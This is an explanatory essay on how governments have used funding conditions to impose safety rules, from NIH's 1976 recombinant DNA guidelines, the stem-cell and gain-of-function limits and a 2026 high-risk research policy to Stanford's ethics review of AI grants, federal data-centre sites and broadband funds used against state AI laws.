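Public money had little to do with the pauses of 2026, because the companies that paused pay for most of their own research. Funding conditions have a longer record in biology. The US government has attached safety rules to grants for genetic research since 1976, although some laboratories could operate without the grants.

### One grant binds the whole institution

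Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could resume safely, and agreed on stricter precautions for experiments with greater estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in the summer of 1976.

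The NIH guidelines are a condition of funding, not a law. A researcher first judges how much containment an experiment needs, and a biosafety committee at the same institution then checks that judgment. The committee must have at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution. A few experiments, such as putting the gene for an extremely lethal toxin into most kinds of bacteria, also need NIH's approval.

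If an institution receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, all such research there must follow the current guidelines (NIH, 2024), whoever funds it. NIH (2002) had to remind researchers that this included private projects. The reason, according to training slides from Nova Southeastern University, is that biosafety means little unless every investigator at an institution observes it.

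If a university breaks the guidelines in a privately funded project, NIH can cut off its money for other recombinant DNA research there or require prior approval of every such project. As a hypothetical example, suppose a university receives $50 million a year from NIH for this research, and a company offers it $4 million for a project that ignores the guidelines. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the university's expected loss is $10 million, which exceeds the $4 million it would gain, so it should refuse. If NIH could withdraw only its own funding for that project, the university would risk nothing, because the company is paying for it.

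NIH has punished researchers who broke the rules, even abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and he lost some of his federal grants as a result. The same penalty would not have affected a researcher without federal grants.

### Why private firms followed the guidelines

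At NIH's public hearing in 1976, some critics worried that research without government money would escape the guidelines, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Such research still can, because NIH only encourages companies it doesn't fund to comply. NIH has made compliance easier for these companies by letting them ask it to protect their trade secrets and by letting members of a company's biosafety committee vote on projects in which they have a financial interest, as long as they don't work on those projects.

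Nobody knows how many firms complied, because firms not bound by the guidelines had no duty to report. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* credits the guidelines with influencing private research, a weaker claim than that firms obeyed them. Some firms did more than they had to. Eli Lilly, for example, sought NIH's approval before using modified bacteria to produce human insulin on a large scale.

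In some places, firms were bound by law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on recombinant DNA on 23 June 1976. After a second hearing two weeks later, it imposed a six-month moratorium and set up a citizens' board, whose members questioned experts for five months, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts. The city then adopted its own rules, which applied to companies as well as universities.

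Those rules applied to Biogen, a biotechnology firm in the city. In 1982, while Biogen was negotiating for permission to grow modified bacteria at 100 times the scale the rules allowed, a technician poured five gallons of them down a sink. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, but its president still had to take samples from the sewers and answer questions from city officials, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*. NIH could not have put that kind of pressure on a firm it didn't fund.

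Firms had other reasons to comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have made the rules binding on everyone, and voluntary compliance made such a law look less necessary. Many of the firms' founders were professors at universities that the guidelines already covered. A company that wanted to sell a drug would eventually have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. Without a record of who complied, it is hard to say which of these plausible motives mattered most.

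NIH also made compliance easier by relaxing the guidelines as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared. AI developers can't count on compliance getting easier, because a more capable model may well need longer and more expensive tests than the last one.

The larger difference is who pays for the leading work. In 1976 most leading genetics laboratories depended on NIH funding. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or at most 1 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. If accepting one such contract brought all of a company's frontier work under safety rules, as one NIH grant does for a university, the company could turn the contract down.

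### The 2001 limits on stem-cell money

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. He objected to the destruction of human embryos and was not acting on safety grounds, but the policy is a good test of what happens when scientists can avoid a funding rule by finding another funder.

Scientists could still legally work on newer lines with private money, but they often needed a second laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego as saying he was limiting his effort in the field because of the time it took.

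In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used publications and citations to measure the policy's effect. They tracked how scientists built on the field's early discoveries before and after the policy, and compared American output with the level predicted from trends elsewhere. American research was 35 to 40 per cent below that level.

Furman and colleagues point out in an earlier draft that the policy allowed the first federal funding this research had ever received. ITIF (2012), a think tank that reported the result, wrongly called the policy a ban on federal funding. Because there was no existing federal budget to lose, the estimate measures how far American scientists fell behind where they would probably have been without the limits.

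Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, after which American research recovered. Furman and colleagues attribute the recovery to researchers at elite American institutions and to Americans who worked with foreign partners. These scientists were probably the best able to find other money or to use laboratories that the limits didn't affect, so the policy held them back least after 2003.

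Some people thought the limits had even increased the total money available. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the limits had prompted states, companies and charities to pay for the work instead. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, which supports the argument, although other funders might have supported a promising field anyway.

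A government that withheld money from careless AI projects should expect a similar pattern. Universities and small start-ups would change their plans, while the richest developers would carry on with private money. They might not even lose two years, because they already have their own laboratories and investors.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed experiments make a virus deadlier or help it spread more easily, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily.

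NIH halted 21 projects and later allowed 10 of them to continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing grant proposals replaced it. The pause stopped at least 11 projects, though some of their scientists may have moved to related work that the government would still fund. A comparison like Furman and colleagues' would be hard to make with so few projects. The count also leaves out any private laboratories that heeded the request, because they didn't have to tell anyone.

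Federal law restricts who may possess certain dangerous microbes and toxins, even when the research is privately funded. But the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some policies in this area apply only to federally funded work. An experiment on a virus outside the restricted list could therefore be ineligible for a federal grant but legal with private funding.

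### Research without federal money since May 2025

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier federal policies on research that could make pathogens more dangerous had not covered work done without federal money. President Trump tried to close this gap in May 2025. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), told officials to suspend federally funded research of this kind. It also gave them 180 days to develop a strategy for controlling such research when it had no federal funding, and to propose any new law they would need.

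The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline for a new policy. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent panel must review borderline projects before an agency can fund them. Each year, the panel may also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said their work raised no such concern.

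A scientist who finds that an experiment may have become dangerous must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, a severe penalty for anyone who depends on grants. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) adds that a false certification may lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. That law raises the penalty by allowing triple damages, and it raises the chance of detection by giving whistleblowers a share of the money recovered.

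The policy does much less about research without federal money than the 2025 order promised. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must identify its privately funded high-risk projects and report them once a year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop the dangerous ones. NIH's guidelines are stricter here because they make privately funded projects at a funded institution follow the same rules as publicly funded ones.

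Institutions that receive no federal money have no duty to report. The policy strongly encourages them to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could affect their eligibility for federal money. That warning should influence a laboratory that hopes to win a grant, but not one that does not plan to apply. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require an act of Congress.

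| Rule | Project with federal money | Private project at a funded institution | Institution without federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, current text | Must comply | Must comply | Encouraged to comply |
| Stem-cell limits, from 2001 | Older cell lines only | Allowed, often with separate facilities | Allowed |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–2017 | No new money for the disputed work | Asked to pause | Asked to pause |
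| High-risk research policy, 2026 | No money for dangerous work | Institution must report it | Encouraged to adopt oversight; may lose future eligibility |

The 2026 policy also leaves a gap in its coverage of biological research that uses AI. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even the use of software to design a new pathogen, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban on funding applies once someone proposes to make the organism. Under this policy alone, a federal grant could therefore pay for an AI model that designs dangerous viruses, although a White House office must convene a group to monitor such work.

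### A review before the grant at Stanford

Stanford University has tried a funding condition on AI research itself. American boards that review research on human subjects look mainly at risks to the people in a study, and federal rules bar them from considering the long-term effects of applying its findings. An AI project can therefore pass review, or not need it, even if its results could later harm many people.

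*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a funding condition at Stanford. Applicants to a grant programme at the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence had to state in writing what risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields responded, sometimes asking for changes, and the institute released no money until the applicants had completed the process.

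The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the exclusion of some people from planning the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who responded to a survey afterwards, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

Researchers' own accounts suggest that a funding condition can change AI research at low cost. The survey's small sample left a margin of error from 37 to 77 per cent. The survey couldn't show whether researchers kept their promises after receiving the money, or whether the changes made anyone safer.

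The researchers probably gave up little by accepting the review, so even a modest award was worth having. A frontier developer would lose far more if it had to delay a model by three months, and none were among Stanford's applicants. The result is encouraging for publicly funded university research, but it provides almost no evidence about companies racing each other.

### Data centres on federal land

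The leading AI companies can do without grants, but they find it harder to get land and electricity quickly. President Biden tried to use this need as leverage on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build large AI data centres, with faster permits and help connecting to the grid.

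In return, companies would have to meet security standards for their buildings, networks and models, and agree to evaluations of how the models they developed there would affect national security. They would also have to cover their own costs and supply clean power. The conditions dealt mainly with theft and national security, so they fell somewhat short of a safety regime, but they would have given the government a say in how some of the largest developers worked.

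President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before anyone had built a data centre under it. He replaced it with an order to speed up permits, and the Department of Energy chose four sites for AI data centres the next day. Officials can still write security terms into a lease, but companies can now seek the land without the standard conditions.

Biden's offer lasted only six months, so we can't tell whether companies would have accepted its terms. A company planning a data centre that will run for 20 years may also doubt that an executive order will outlast the next election. NIH's guidelines aren't a statute either, but they have lasted for half a century, probably because scientists helped to write them and compliance became easier. A lease that contained the safety conditions could provide some of the same stability, because a later president could not easily cancel them for everyone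 at once and the company would still need the land.

### Money as a weapon against state AI laws

A government can also use funding conditions to reduce oversight. In 2025 the Senate considered a version of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that would have denied states a share of a new $500 million broadband fund if they regulated AI. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

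In December 2025 President Trump tried a similar approach without Congress, ordering the Department of Commerce to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. The programme brings internet connections to places that lack them, so the people who stood to lose might be rural households with no ties to the AI industry.

The order had a weak legal basis. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal money for states must be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the spending, and Congress had already set the terms of this programme in 2021. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia separately opposed efforts by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress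 With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's campaign as stalled in the courts, although it mentions only threatened lawsuits. The uncertainty still affected the broadband programme at that point.

The threat did not stop New York and Illinois from completing their frontier AI laws in 2026. It may have made some legislators more cautious. New York's governor negotiated a milder law in the same month as the order, but the industry had begun lobbying her for changes well before that. California kept SB 53. Its share of the programme is about $1.9 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the state spends in a year, so California, like the richest stem-cell laboratories, could afford to lose the money.

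Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is a similar case. Because the company could do without public money, it kept a safeguard that a developer dependent on federal contracts might have removed.
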